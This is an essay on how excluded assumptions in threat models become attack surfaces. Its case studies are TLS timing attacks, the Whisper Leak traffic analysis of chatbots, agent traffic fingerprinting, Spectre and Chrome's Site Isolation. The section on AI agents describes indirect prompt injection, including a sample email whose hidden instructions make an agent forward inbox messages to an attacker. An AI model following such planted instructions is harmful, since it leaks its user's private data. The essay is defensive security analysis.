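# How declared out-of-scope assumptions become the attack surface of AI agent systems

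## What a threat model leaves out and why

A threat model is a statement of what a computer system protects, against which attackers, and under which assumptions. Designers use it to decide what to defend, and maintainers use it to decide whether a reported flaw is theirs to fix. Every threat model leaves some attacks out, usually for a decent reason, and designers often publish both the omission and the reason. An attacker who finds the defended route too hard can still try one the designers excluded, so the excluded route remains part of the system's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can influence or observe the system. This is an old problem in encryption, processors and software distribution, and it has returned with AI agents, which are language models that take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line.

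### The parts of a threat model

An asset is anything of value in the system, such as a customer's messages or a signing key. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), written for people who develop web standards, describes an attack as the way somebody carries out a threat against an asset by exploiting a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the asset or in a control that protects it. The guide calls damage to people "harm".

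*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) defines a threat model almost entirely by the information, computing power and control of the system that designers assume an attacker has. In its example, the model behind most internet protocols, designers assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network and can read, delete, alter or forge any packet. They also assume that the computers at the two ends have not been compromised. Rescorla and Korver acknowledge that protecting a conversation when one end has been compromised is extraordinarily difficult, though a good protocol can limit the damage.

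A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust, and something must check the data or requests that cross it. The classic case is the boundary between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of an operating system. Microsoft calls this a "security boundary" in its Windows documentation, while the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack, in *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, would normally call it a trust boundary.

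The trusted computing base is the set of components behind the boundaries that must behave correctly for the security claims to hold. "Trusted" means only that the design relies on them. Microsoft counts the administrators of a Windows machine, who can already switch off its security features, as part of this base. A way for an administrator to tamper with the kernel therefore does not violate Microsoft's security guarantees.

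### Why something has to stay out

Rescorla and Korver write that the purpose of a threat model is both to identify the threats that concern the designers and to rule others explicitly out of scope. Some threats have to be ruled out because a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker can break nearly anything. A claim of security that sets no limit on the attacker is therefore false for almost every product, and a tester working from it would not know when to stop.

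In the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, a laboratory checks a product against a document called a security target, which sets out the threats, the policies the product must enforce, and the assumptions about its surroundings. Under the scheme's *CC:2022* (2022), evaluators take those assumptions as true and do not test them. It is hard to see how a certificate could mean anything otherwise, because a laboratory that also had to vouch for each buyer's staff, building and network would have to start again for every buyer.

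Cost also limits what a threat model covers. On denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users, Rescorla and Korver concede that some defences would be desirable but cost too much. They advise designers to spend where an attack is severe relative to the cost of stopping it. They add that technology changes both severity and cost, so the set of attacks worth defending against changes too. This applies beyond denial of service. Any exclusion based on cost reflects prices at the time of writing, and it stays in the published text even after those prices change.

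Other exclusions cover attacks that a component cannot prevent. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, excludes attacks by a person who has logged in to a device as its user, or who can run software with that user's privileges. Such a person can replace the browser's own files, so no code inside the browser could give a serious guarantee against them. The argument is convincing, but it leaves the defense to others, so the FAQ recommends disk encryption, screen locks and a separate account for each person who shares the machine.

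### Where designers write exclusions down

Internet standards have the most explicit rule. Each must include a section on security considerations, and Rescorla and Korver require its authors to describe "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)". The authors must then list the attacks that are in scope and say which of them the protocol withstands and which it does not. This separates admitted weaknesses, which stay on record as failures of the protocol, from excluded attacks, which are treated as outside its purpose. Authors also may not assume without saying so that a firewall will shield their protocol. They must consider its use across the whole internet, even if only to justify excluding it. These guidelines are still in force as one of the two documents in *BCP 72*, the current best practice of the IETF, which publishes internet standards.

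In a Common Criteria security target, the equivalent is the list of assumptions. The standard's examples include that users will not write down their passwords, that the product will stand in a room that limits electromagnetic emissions, and that nobody will connect it to an untrusted network. If a buyer's office does not meet these assumptions, the product may be unable to provide all of its security functions. The target may include assumptions only about the product's surroundings, never about the behaviour of the product itself, but its writers have some freedom to decide where the product ends. When a third-party component comes without the evidence an evaluation needs, they place it in the surroundings, and its correct working becomes a requirement on the surroundings. Evaluators can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, which limits this freedom somewhat,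 but only at evaluation time.

Open-source projects tend to put their security policy in a file called SECURITY.md, which sits beside the code. *Adding a security policy to your repository*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, asks only for the supported versions and a way to report vulnerabilities. Some projects also list attacks they don't promise to stop. The *SECURITY.md* for Mbed TLS, an encryption library, gives no guarantees against certain local side channels. A side channel is information that leaks from how a system runs, rather than through its intended output. In the excluded cases, the attacker's code runs on the same device and has access to a sensor that happens to pick up the physical state of the hardware. The file says that users worried about this must look to the platform for a remedy.

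The *Security Policy* web page for OpenSSL, another very widely used encryption library, has the same function. It excludes side channels on the same physical system, processor flaws, deliberately induced hardware faults, and physical observation such as measuring power consumption. It also excludes crashes that affect only the library's command-line utility, and applications that expose the wrong functions to an attacker's data. The project may still fix such problems, but it will not issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for them. Many organisations use that catalogue to decide what to patch, so the exclusions affect which problems they hear about as well as which attacks the library resists.

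Product documentation can work the same way. By default, Microsoft issues a security update for a reported Windows flaw only if the flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Other flaws may be fixed in a later version. A familiar example is User Account Control, the prompt that asks for consent before a program changes the system. Microsoft classes it as an extra layer of defence with limits by design, and by default does not issue security updates for ways around it.

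Bug bounty rules, which set out the reports a company will pay for, are a less reliable guide. OpenAI (2026) opened a programme in March for safety problems in its products. It excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, but accepts cases where an attacker's text hijacks somebody else's agent, provided the hijack works at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google excluded both jailbreaks and prompt injections, meaning text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Google treats both as content problems. It does pay for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, so an injection that leads to theft presumably qualifies because of the theft.

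Both lists set out what a company will pay outsiders to find, and neither is a threat model. Google still wants to hear about the excluded problems through reporting tools in its products, and OpenAI runs private programmes on some kinds of jailbreak. OpenAI reasonably requires an attack to work at least half the time, which filters out flukes, but an attacker who can send the same message to ten thousand people would be satisfied with a success rate of one in a hundred.

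### Assumptions nobody wrote down

All of these are declared exclusions: attacks, attackers or components that a published document places outside the design's defences. A tacit assumption is one that a design depends on but nobody wrote down. Email provides an early example. RFC 821, a standard for delivering internet mail, had no section on security because the rules of the time did not require one. The security section of a later revision, which Rescorla and Korver reprint, acknowledges that even fairly casual users can make a message appear to come from someone else. That weakness already existed under RFC 821. Rescorla and Korver also warn of protocols that were designed for closed networks and that other people later put on the open internet, which created serious vulnerabilities. The original designers may have made no error in such cases, because they relied on the closed network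 for protection.

Some assumptions are written down only later, and doing so can change what counts as a vulnerability. Before OpenSSL published its list of excluded attacks, the project sometimes issued CVEs for attacks of the same kinds. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, admit in *security-model-strategy.md* that their security model "is not yet well documented", then explain that Node.js has no sandbox and trusts the code it runs not to be malicious. Elsewhere, the project lists the operating system as trusted and pays no bounty for flaws that can be exploited only after the operating system is compromised. Either text would have helped a developer who thought Node.js could safely run untrusted code.

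Some declarations are so broad that they are barely more informative than silence. Microsoft lists a few Windows components that people commonly mistake for security boundaries, then adds that nothing is a boundary unless the company has named it as one. This rule is clear for handling reports but less useful to customers, because it covers thousands of components without giving a reason for any of them. The short list of named non-boundaries, which has grown since 2018, is more useful because each entry comes with an explanation that readers can dispute.

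Declaring an exclusion is useful mainly because someone can notice if the written reason for it turns out to be wrong. But the people at risk may not have read that reason. An office worker whose software contains OpenSSL has almost certainly never seen OpenSSL's list of exclusions.

### Why AI agents strain a fixed boundary

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, gives a working definition in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. NIST, the US standards institute, stresses that such systems plan and take autonomous actions that affect real systems.

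Agents read text from strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of, say, a web page all as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender that contains hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. This kind of injection is called indirect because it reaches the model through something the agent reads rather than the user's prompt.

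The trusted computing base of an agent system is also awkward to define. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts the model's weights and standing instructions inside the base, along with the sandbox that confines its tools and the store that holds its passwords. It also treats the model as an untrusted generator of code and tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives. These positions are compatible because the first concerns tampering with the model and the second concerns its behaviour when nobody has tampered with it. But in an ordinary design, the rest of the system can use the output of an intact trusted component without guarding against it, while an agent system needs a guard on everything the model produces, even when the model is intact.

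An agent also holds its user's authority. The Chromium developers excluded attackers who can run software as the user because they already control everything the user controls. For a browser on a private laptop, an attacker needed a stolen password or a malicious program to get that access. An agent with a command line already has it, and takes in text from people who could never have logged in. The exclusion is still logical, but that access may have become much easier for an attacker to get.

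A threat model can also leave out tools added after release. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers keep directories of vetted tools but let users and companies add their own. Each addition changes what the agent can read, what it can alter and where it can send information. Practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta" when the same agent can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and can send information to outsiders. A suggested precaution is to make sure that no agent ever has all three abilities at once. A maker could ship an agent that meets this condition, and a customer could then give it all three by adding one connector, with no change to the maker's code or threat model.

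Governments have started to address the security of AI agents. In January, NIST asked for public comment in the Federal Register (2026), focusing on risks from embedding models in software rather than those that agents share with other programs. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring novel threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. On 1 May, the US agency CISA (2026) announced guidance in which six national cyber agencies, including ASD's ACSC in Australia, recommend that organisations align the risks of agents with their existing security model. This advice is sound but incomplete, because an existing model keeps its exclusions, which were written for software that did not take instructions from the email it processed.

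### An office assistant

A software company might sell other firms an assistant that reads an employee's mail and calendar invitations, drafts replies, and writes and runs small programs on the employee's computer, for instance to add up the expenses in an attached spreadsheet. The assistant has the employee's permissions, and the employee or the firm's IT department can connect it to more tools through MCP. The company might exclude four things from its threat model. It offers no defence against an observer who learns something from the timing or size alone of the encrypted traffic between the assistant and its model. It trusts any connector the customer installs, including later updates. It accepts whatever settings and code are in a folder that the employee has marked as trusted. If the text of a message or invitation steers the assistant into an action the employee had already permitted,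 the company regards that as a known limitation of language models, not a vulnerability in its product.

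## Timing channels: from the TLS standard to streamed AI answers

The makers of the office assistant excluded observers who learn something from the timing or size of encrypted traffic. Exclusions of this kind are at least twenty years old in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In *The TLS Protocol*, the specification of version 1.1, Dierks and Rescorla (2006) told programmers how to close a known timing leak but admitted that the remedy left a "small timing channel". They wrote that this channel was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable", because existing integrity checks work on large blocks of data and the timing signal is small. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) repeats the admission word for word.

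This declared exclusion is better than most because Dierks and Rescorla identified the leak and gave a reason for tolerating it. But they cited no measurement and did not say how close an attacker would have to be or how many attempts the attacker could make.

### Why the time depended on the data

The leak affected CBC, an encryption mode that handles data in blocks of fixed size. Before encrypting a message, the sender attaches an integrity check, a short code that lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender then adds padding, filler that brings the total to a whole number of blocks. The integrity check covers the message but not the padding. An attacker on the network can therefore alter an encrypted record, send it on, and try to find out whether the padding still looked valid after decryption. Each answer reveals a little about the original text, and with enough answers the attacker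 can recover all of it.

The designers of TLS learned of this in 2002. They first used the same error message for bad padding and a failed integrity check, which helped for about a year. But servers skipped the integrity check when they found bad padding, so a quick error still meant bad padding. Dierks and Rescorla therefore told programmers to compute the check in every case.

That left a difficulty, because a server that finds bad padding can't tell where the message ends. Dierks and Rescorla suggested assuming that there was no padding, which makes the server check slightly more data than it would with valid padding. The usual check processes data 64 bytes at a time, so the extra data often adds no work. If it spills over into another 64 bytes, the server does another round of work, which the cryptographer Matthew Green put at 500 to 1,000 processor cycles in Cryptography Engineering's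 *Attack of the week* (2013). The large block size that was supposed to be reassuring did hide most differences in length, but it turned the rest into a jump in processing time. An attacker who controls the length of a record can decide where that jump falls.

Timing attacks were well known by 2006. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to do private-key calculations can reveal the key. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a private key from an OpenSSL web server over a local network.

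Some programmers also knew about this leak. Adam Langley, who later wrote OpenSSL's fix, had described it in a comment in the Go programming language's TLS code, which he reprinted in ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013). He outlined how an attacker could decrypt a record byte by byte, but left the code alone because it behaved as OpenSSL did, "so we leak only as much as they do". A research team studying TLS traffic in 2012 found effectively the same channel and dismissed it as too small to measure over a network. By then other people had adopted the standard's judgement, and it seems nobody had tested it.

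### Lucky Thirteen

AlFardan and Paterson, of Royal Holloway, University of London, tested this in their 2013 paper *Lucky Thirteen*. They put a client, an attacker and a server running OpenSSL on the same local network. To recover text, the attacker had to detect a single extra round of the integrity check, which takes less than a microsecond. Ordinary network jitter can easily hide a difference that small, but they detected it by repeating each measurement many times and comparing medians and other percentiles.

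TLS ends a session at the first bad record, so the attacker gets one guess per session. The attack therefore needs a secret that appears in the same place in many sessions, as a cookie or password often does. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that recovering one block of text would take about 2<sup>23</sup> sessions (8.4 million), or 64 hours in their laboratory. They did not run that version in full against TLS, but they recovered a single byte with complete reliability in 2<sup>16</sup> sessions (about 65,500) when they already knew the byte next to it.

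Other versions of the attack needed fewer sessions. If the text uses only the 64 characters common in web credentials, recovering a block takes about 2<sup>19</sup> sessions, or 524,000. They estimated about 8,200 sessions for each byte of a cookie if a malicious script in the victim's browser opens the connections. They thank Eric Rescorla, a co-author of the sentence they refuted, for pointing out how much a browser script would help.

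DTLS, a variant of TLS for traffic such as voice and games, was much more vulnerable. Its specification repeated the same advice about padding, but a DTLS server can continue a session after a bad record, so an attacker can make every guess within one session and send records in bursts that magnify the delay. AlFardan and Paterson called this attack fully practical, even from a distance. Tolerating the small timing channel had been more reasonable in TLS, which ends the session after one bad record. Dierks and Rescorla had not mentioned that their advice depended on this behavior. Their declared exclusion therefore rested on an unstated assumption, which failed when other designers reused the advice.

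On the paper's web page, AlFardan and Paterson wrote that the attacks on TLS itself did not pose a significant danger to ordinary users in their current form, because the attacker had to be determined, close to the target and able to generate enough sessions. They added that attacks only get better with time. They ran no tests from outside the local network and expected the attack to fail beyond a couple of network hops. But a hostile network provider is close enough, and in some cases another customer of the same cloud service is too.

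The 2006 judgement was still roughly right in 2013 for somebody browsing at home, but it was wrong for a server with an attacker nearby, and badly wrong for DTLS. Green attributed the change partly to hardware, since most new computers had a cycle counter that programs could easily read, and partly to better statistics. Neither shows that the original reasoning was careless. It became outdated, and nobody was assigned to check it under the standard.

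A mathematical proof had not helped either. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues proved that this part of TLS was secure, provided that an attacker could not tell why a decryption had failed. The proof still holds, but real implementations did not meet its condition. Formal defences against prompt injection that leave timing out may fail in the same way.

### Repairs with assumptions of their own

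AlFardan and Paterson alerted the IETF in November 2012, and nine suppliers released fixes between 30 January and 19 February 2013. The researchers proposed making the server do the same number of rounds whatever the padding looked like. When they tried this on OpenSSL, the gap in one of their tests was still 0.32 microseconds, down from about 2.5.

Langley's fix for OpenSSL was stricter and took about 500 lines. It was meant to make the processor execute the same instructions and access the same memory whatever the secret data contained. An early version still leaked timing information because Langley had assumed that identical instructions take identical time, but Intel's division instruction takes longer for some numbers than for others. Rejecting a record took a median of 18,020 cycles with a lot of padding and 18,004 with a little. The difference was probably too small to exploit, but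 Langley removed it anyway because programmers had already wrongly believed twice that they had solved the problem.

Langley gave a further reason for such thoroughness on ImperialViolet, warning that code exposed only to a network today may later run on the same machine as an attacker, who can then take much finer measurements. Under OpenSSL's current security policy, a timing leak exploited from the same machine would not get a CVE.

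Other libraries chose repairs that took less work. Amazon's s2n, released in 2015, evened out the work only roughly and added random delays far longer than the signal. AlFardan and Paterson had already found random delays surprisingly ineffective, because an attacker can average them out. Researchers who attacked s2n that year found a quicker way. The delays came in steps of roughly a microsecond, so the researchers removed the whole microseconds from each timing and looked at the remainder, where the much smaller signal was still visible. The designers of s2n had assumed that a large random delay would hide a small signal, which would have been nearly true if the delay had been random at scales below a microsecond too.

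A more common compromise is called "pseudo constant time". The code does about the same amount of work each time, but the parts of memory it accesses still depend on the secret. This is adequate if nobody can observe the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs on one machine share. In 2018 researchers attacked four fully patched libraries of this type from a neighbouring virtual machine, as another cloud customer might, and showed that they could recover most of the encrypted text. They also found serious bugs in all four libraries. In three of them, the bugs allowed attacks similar to Lucky Thirteen over a network, without a shared cache. Processor flaws such as Spectre have since made it even riskier to keep secrets on a shared machine.

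The repairs continued. Trusted Firmware's change log for Mbed TLS, the library formerly named PolarSSL, records a fix for another attack of this family, by a local attacker who can observe the cache. The flaw affected only connections that did not use a later extension, which applies the integrity check after encryption.

That exception suggests the lasting remedy, authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy and the integrity check in one operation and leaves no unprotected padding to probe. It had been available since TLS 1.2, but in a January 2013 survey of 200,000 websites, only 11.4% supported that version. For years the realistic choice was to keep patching CBC. TLS 1.3 dropped it in 2018.

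### What TLS 1.3 leaves visible

Even without CBC, anyone who can watch a TLS 1.3 connection can see how large each encrypted message is and when it passes. In an appendix on traffic analysis in *RFC 8446*, the TLS 1.3 specification, Rescorla (2018) states that the protocol is open to attacks based on both and provides no specific defence. Such attacks are easiest when there are few possible messages to tell apart, as with a video service that has a fixed catalogue, but Rescorla adds that they yield usable information in more complicated cases too. TLS 1.3 leaves each application to decide whether to pad its messages or send empty ones as cover, and Rescorla warns that robust defences will probably slow the traffic and increase its volume.

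This exclusion is much better than the 2006 sentence. It describes the attack and when it works best, makes application developers responsible for the defense, and includes the trade-off involved. It also makes no prediction about what attackers will manage, so it cannot go out of date in the same way. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the IETF's July reissue of the standard, kept the passage almost unchanged. Its weakness is that developers have to know the defense is their responsibility, and many use TLS through a library without ever reading the standard.

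### Whisper Leak

TLS leaves applications to hide the size and timing of their traffic, and chatbots are poorly suited to doing so. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services send tokens as soon as they are ready, singly or in small groups, so that the user sees the answer appear. Modern TLS encryption adds a constant amount to the size of whatever it encrypts, so packet sizes follow token lengths. The gaps between packets reflect how the model is working. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues inferred token lengths from packet sizes and used a second language model to guess the text of the answers.

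In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked a narrower question, whether an observer can tell what a conversation is about. The observer, who might be an internet provider, a government agency or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi, records the encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt or alter it. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model, put each to a chatbot 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They varied the spacing slightly to make every query unique, so that stored answers would not distort the timing. They then trained three types of classifier on packet sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 unseen phrasings. They did this for 28 commercially available models.

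The scores combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier for each model scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 exceeded 98%, but their table does not support that. Models from Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek were among the most exposed. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova Lite scored lowest at 71%. For most models, packet sizes revealed much more than timing did.

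A real observer would be looking for something rare, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a case with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they report 100% precision while catching 5% to 20% of the target conversations. If those figures hold, a government could identify up to a fifth of the people asking about a forbidden subject without flagging anyone else.

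The figures are too coarse to support that. Four of the models drop from 100% precision at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what one false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce. That rate is more than four false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations, and the projection includes only one genuine conversation for every 10,000. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that there were no false alarms in a sample of roughly 2,300, which cannot rule out several in every 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

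The unrelated questions also came from a random sample of Quora, which contains few questions about tax fraud or bribery, so the experiment shows little about whether a classifier would confuse those topics with money laundering. But the classifiers improved when McDonald and Bar Or collected more traffic for one model, and a long conversation, or several by the same person, would probably reveal more than the single questions they tested. On balance, the leak is well established for most of these models, but its value for mass surveillance is still uncertain.

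### Defences and who adopted them

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. For GPT-4o mini, adding text of random length to each packet lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Injecting packets also typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The defences were much less effective on this model than on most. For most of the models in the grouping test, groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk, but made the answer appear in larger jumps. Sending packets of uniform size at a fixed rate would protect better than any of these defences, but would use more bandwidth and add more delay.

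Some providers, including Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, were already grouping tokens. McDonald and Bar Or think they probably did so to reduce network events or screen updates, not to stop eavesdroppers. A product team could remove the grouping to make the display smoother without knowing that it had protected anybody. Grouping is also unreliable protection, since the attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's models, which sent more than four tokens at a time.

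The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, after rating the problem as moderately severe. All the scores date from before these fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft both chose random padding, which the network company Cloudflare had adopted in 2024 after the work of Weiss and colleagues. Some providers declined to act, and several did not reply despite repeated attempts to contact them. McDonald and Bar Or name neither group, so customers of the remaining services cannot tell from the paper whether their provider refused, did not reply or was still considering the problem.

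McDonald and Bar Or conclude that the leak remaining after random padding probably poses no practical risk "under current attack techniques", but that better methods could change this. Dierks and Rescorla made a similar judgement in 2006. Unlike theirs, this one is based on a measurement and comes with an explicit warning that it may stop being true, but still nobody is responsible for repeating the test.

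### Recognising agents by their traffic

An agent's traffic reveals more to an observer because agents do more than produce text. An agent that searches the web pauses while it waits for results, then sends a summary in a burst. One that draws a picture writes a description, pauses, then sends a large file. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded such patterns between users and agents and trained a classifier on the number of packets and the volume of data in successive time slices. The classifier identified which of five kinds of activity was under way with 94.1% accuracy. It identified which of 50 specialised agents the user was talking to with 86.7% accuracy when the traffic could only come from those 50. Performance fell somewhat when the traffic could also come from other agents.

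The agents a person uses may reveal their occupation. A doctor might consult a diagnostic agent, and a programmer a debugging one. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and gave their system three guesses at each user's group. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, one of the guesses was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance if the groups were equally common. Across all 923 occupations in their data, the figure fell to 58.9%. They also report 69.1% for 49 real people, based on their preferences among agents.

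The occupational result depends on people using many specialised agents. Someone who uses one general assistant for every task reveals less through the choice of agent, though an observer could probably still infer the type of activity. The simulated users also followed patterns from an occupational database, which presumably made them easier to classify than people who also make personal requests at work.

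The office assistant runs its small programs on the employee's own computer, so that part of its work never crosses the network, but it still has to contact the model after each step. An observer on a hotel network would see those exchanges, separated by pauses that last as long as each program takes to run. Padding the tokens of an answer, the fix that OpenAI and Microsoft chose, would not change the pauses.

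## Spectre and Chrome's rewritten threat model

Langley's repair for Lucky Thirteen works only if the programmer knows which instructions the processor executes. In January 2018, *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues) showed that programmers often did not know this, because modern processors run ahead into instructions that a program should never have reached, discard the results, and leave traces that an attacker can read. Chrome's developers responded by rewriting their threat model and publishing the new one.

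### The contract between processor and software

Programmers write software for an instruction set, which defines the operations that a family of processors can perform. It specifies what each operation must leave in memory and in the registers, the small slots that hold the values a processor is working on. Because it specifies almost nothing about how long an operation takes, what the processor keeps in its cache, or how it predicts what a program will do next, chip designers can build faster processors that still run old programs.

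In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), Mcilroy, Sevcik and three other Google engineers expressed this contract mathematically, drawing on their work on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In their model, σ is the state the contract describes, and μ is the full state of the real chip, including its caches and prediction tables. A function R maps each μ to the σ it represents. If the contract takes a program from σ to σ′, a correct chip goes from some μ with R(μ) = σ to some μ′ with R(μ′) = σ′.

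The leak arises because many values of μ can stand for the same σ. A program can receive a secret bit, erase it from everything the contract covers, and still leave the chip in state μ₀ or μ₁ depending on the bit, with R(μ₀) = R(μ₁). If the next operation runs faster from μ₀ than from μ₁, anyone who can time it can recover the bit. The chip still satisfies the contract, so even a processor that engineers have proved correct can leak.

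### How discarded work leaks

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred processor cycles. Suppose a program needs that value to check whether a request is within the permitted range. While the value is being fetched, the processor predicts the result of the check from earlier results, saves a checkpoint and continues on that basis. This is called speculative execution. A correct prediction saves time, and after a wrong one the processor returns to the checkpoint with very little lost.

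An attacker can exploit this by first making several legitimate requests, which train the processor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then makes an out-of-range request. The processor predicts success again, reads a secret it should not access, and uses the secret to choose another memory location to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the data from that location stays in the cache. The attacker then times some reads, and the fast one reveals the location, and therefore the secret. By repeating this, the attacker can work through the victim's memory.

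Kocher and colleagues confirmed the weakness on Intel, AMD and Arm-based phone processors. They read the whole memory of a test program they had written, and used JavaScript to read data from the browser running it. Other researchers later used speculative execution to attack enclaves, processor areas meant to be sealed off even from the operating system.

Mcilroy and colleagues point out that earlier timing attacks could observe only work that a program actually did, so programmers could concentrate on the few routines that handled keys. Spectre can also reach data that no part of the program is using at the time. Carefully written encryption code was also exposed, because its programmers had considered only the instructions that the program officially executes.

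### An assumption without a sentence

Dierks and Rescorla had published the claim that AlFardan and Paterson refuted, but the assumption that Spectre refuted was mostly tacit. Chip designers knew that their processors routinely executed the wrong instructions, and they took care to undo the results. According to Kocher and colleagues, these errors "were previously assumed not to have any security implications". The makers of operating systems, browsers and encryption libraries all depended on that assumption.

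The techniques Spectre relied on were already public. Researchers had attacked encryption through the cache by 2005 and through branch prediction by 2007. Mcilroy and colleagues write that "top minds" nevertheless overlooked the flaw for decades. If designers had written down that work the processor discards is harmless, somebody might have tested the claim, but that was not guaranteed, since the TLS sentence stood in public for seven years.

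Intel's manual came closest, stating that certain instructions constrain speculation because the processor discards speculative results. That is weaker than a promise that speculation will not happen or will not leak. Intel engineers who read a draft of the Spectre paper said they would redefine one of these instructions as a barrier to speculation. Kocher and colleagues wanted a much larger change, with instruction sets that specify what a processor may and may not reveal. Academics have since written formal definitions of what code may leak during speculation, and others have borrowed this approach to define security for AI agents.

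### Chrome's new premise

A process is a running program with its own memory, and the operating system stops one process from reading another's. Chrome displays web pages in several processes called renderers, which have few privileges. Before 2018, a single renderer often held pages from different websites. *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (Reis, 2018) explains that a frame or pop-up from another site typically shared a process with the page that opened it. Checks inside the browser enforced the rule that one site may not read another's data.

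*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that this design relied on the belief that software checks could protect sensitive data inside a process even while that process ran untrustworthy code. The belief had failed by the time the paper was written, but it had been reasonable, since browsers had adopted multiple processes about ten years earlier mainly to stop malicious pages from installing software on the computer.

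Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (29 May 2018) reverses that belief. It assumes that active content, such as a page's JavaScript, can read "any and all data" in the process that hosts it, and notes that several independent groups had already built working exploits. A check inside the process can therefore no longer protect a secret, so the browser has to keep the secret out of the process altogether. For instance, saved passwords and card numbers should not enter a renderer until the user has shown that they intend to use them there.

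Chrome's engineers also considered two less demanding remedies, but decided that neither could be the main defence. The first was to make the browser's clocks less precise. They found it difficult even to list all the clocks available to a web page, and surprisingly coarse ones were still useful to an attacker. Mcilroy and colleagues later explained why by proving that an attacker can amplify any timing difference until the available clock can measure it. The second was to remove the code patterns that Spectre exploits. Removing the obvious ones would delay attackers, but a program as large as a renderer probably contains too many to find.

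The main defence was therefore Site Isolation, which limits each renderer process to documents from one site. A filter also blocks many attempts to pull another site's private data into the process by requesting it as if it were an image or script.

Google was able to do this quickly because its engineers had already been working on Site Isolation for several years for a different reason, to limit the damage when an attacker exploits an ordinary bug and takes over a renderer. The implementation runs to almost 450,000 lines of code, which a team probably could not have started in January and finished by the summer. In July 2018 Reis announced that Site Isolation was on for 99% of desktop users.

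Site Isolation increased Chrome's memory use by about 10% according to the threat model's estimate, 10–13% according to the launch announcement, and 9–13% according to the 2019 paper, which also found that pages took up to 2.25% longer to load. The memory increase was larger on many Android phones and could be prohibitive. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome for Android received the feature only in version 77, and only for sites that users log in to. Because Site Isolation needs this extra memory, someone reading the same page on a laptop and a phone may have different protection. Mozilla began a similar project for Firefox in April 2018 and started rolling it out in 2021 (The Hacker News, 2021).

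### What the new threat model excludes

The rewritten document has its own exclusions, including attacks that read the memory of another process. It argues that hardware and operating system makers must restore the boundary between processes, and that an application can do nothing if they fail. It also accepts that one graphics process handles data from every site. Chromium's developers did not believe that an attacker could control speculative execution there well enough to exploit it, but they invited evidence to the contrary.

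A third gap comes from the definition of a site. Two subdomains of the same registered domain count as one site and may share a process, even though the web's usual security rule treats them as separate origins. Reis and colleagues kept this definition because strict separation would have broken some pages that change their origin while running, an old feature used in up to 13.4% of page loads.

In 2021 the Spook.js attack showed that data in shared processes was still at risk. That July, Google stopped browser extensions from sharing processes with each other and isolated sites where users log in through another company's account, according to The Hacker News (2021). Chromium had declared in 2018 that a renderer would not be a perfect compartment, so Google had to extend its existing plan but did not need a new premise.

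Chrome's exclusion of reads across processes has also been challenged. In grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, a researcher describes what he believes is the first complete attack of this kind on a real program. He adds that nearly all software authors ignore the danger and do not switch on the available processor barrier. Chrome was the only exception he had seen. Its developers seem to have guarded against an attack that their threat model leaves others to prevent, which is sensible when a precaution is available and the others may be slow to act.

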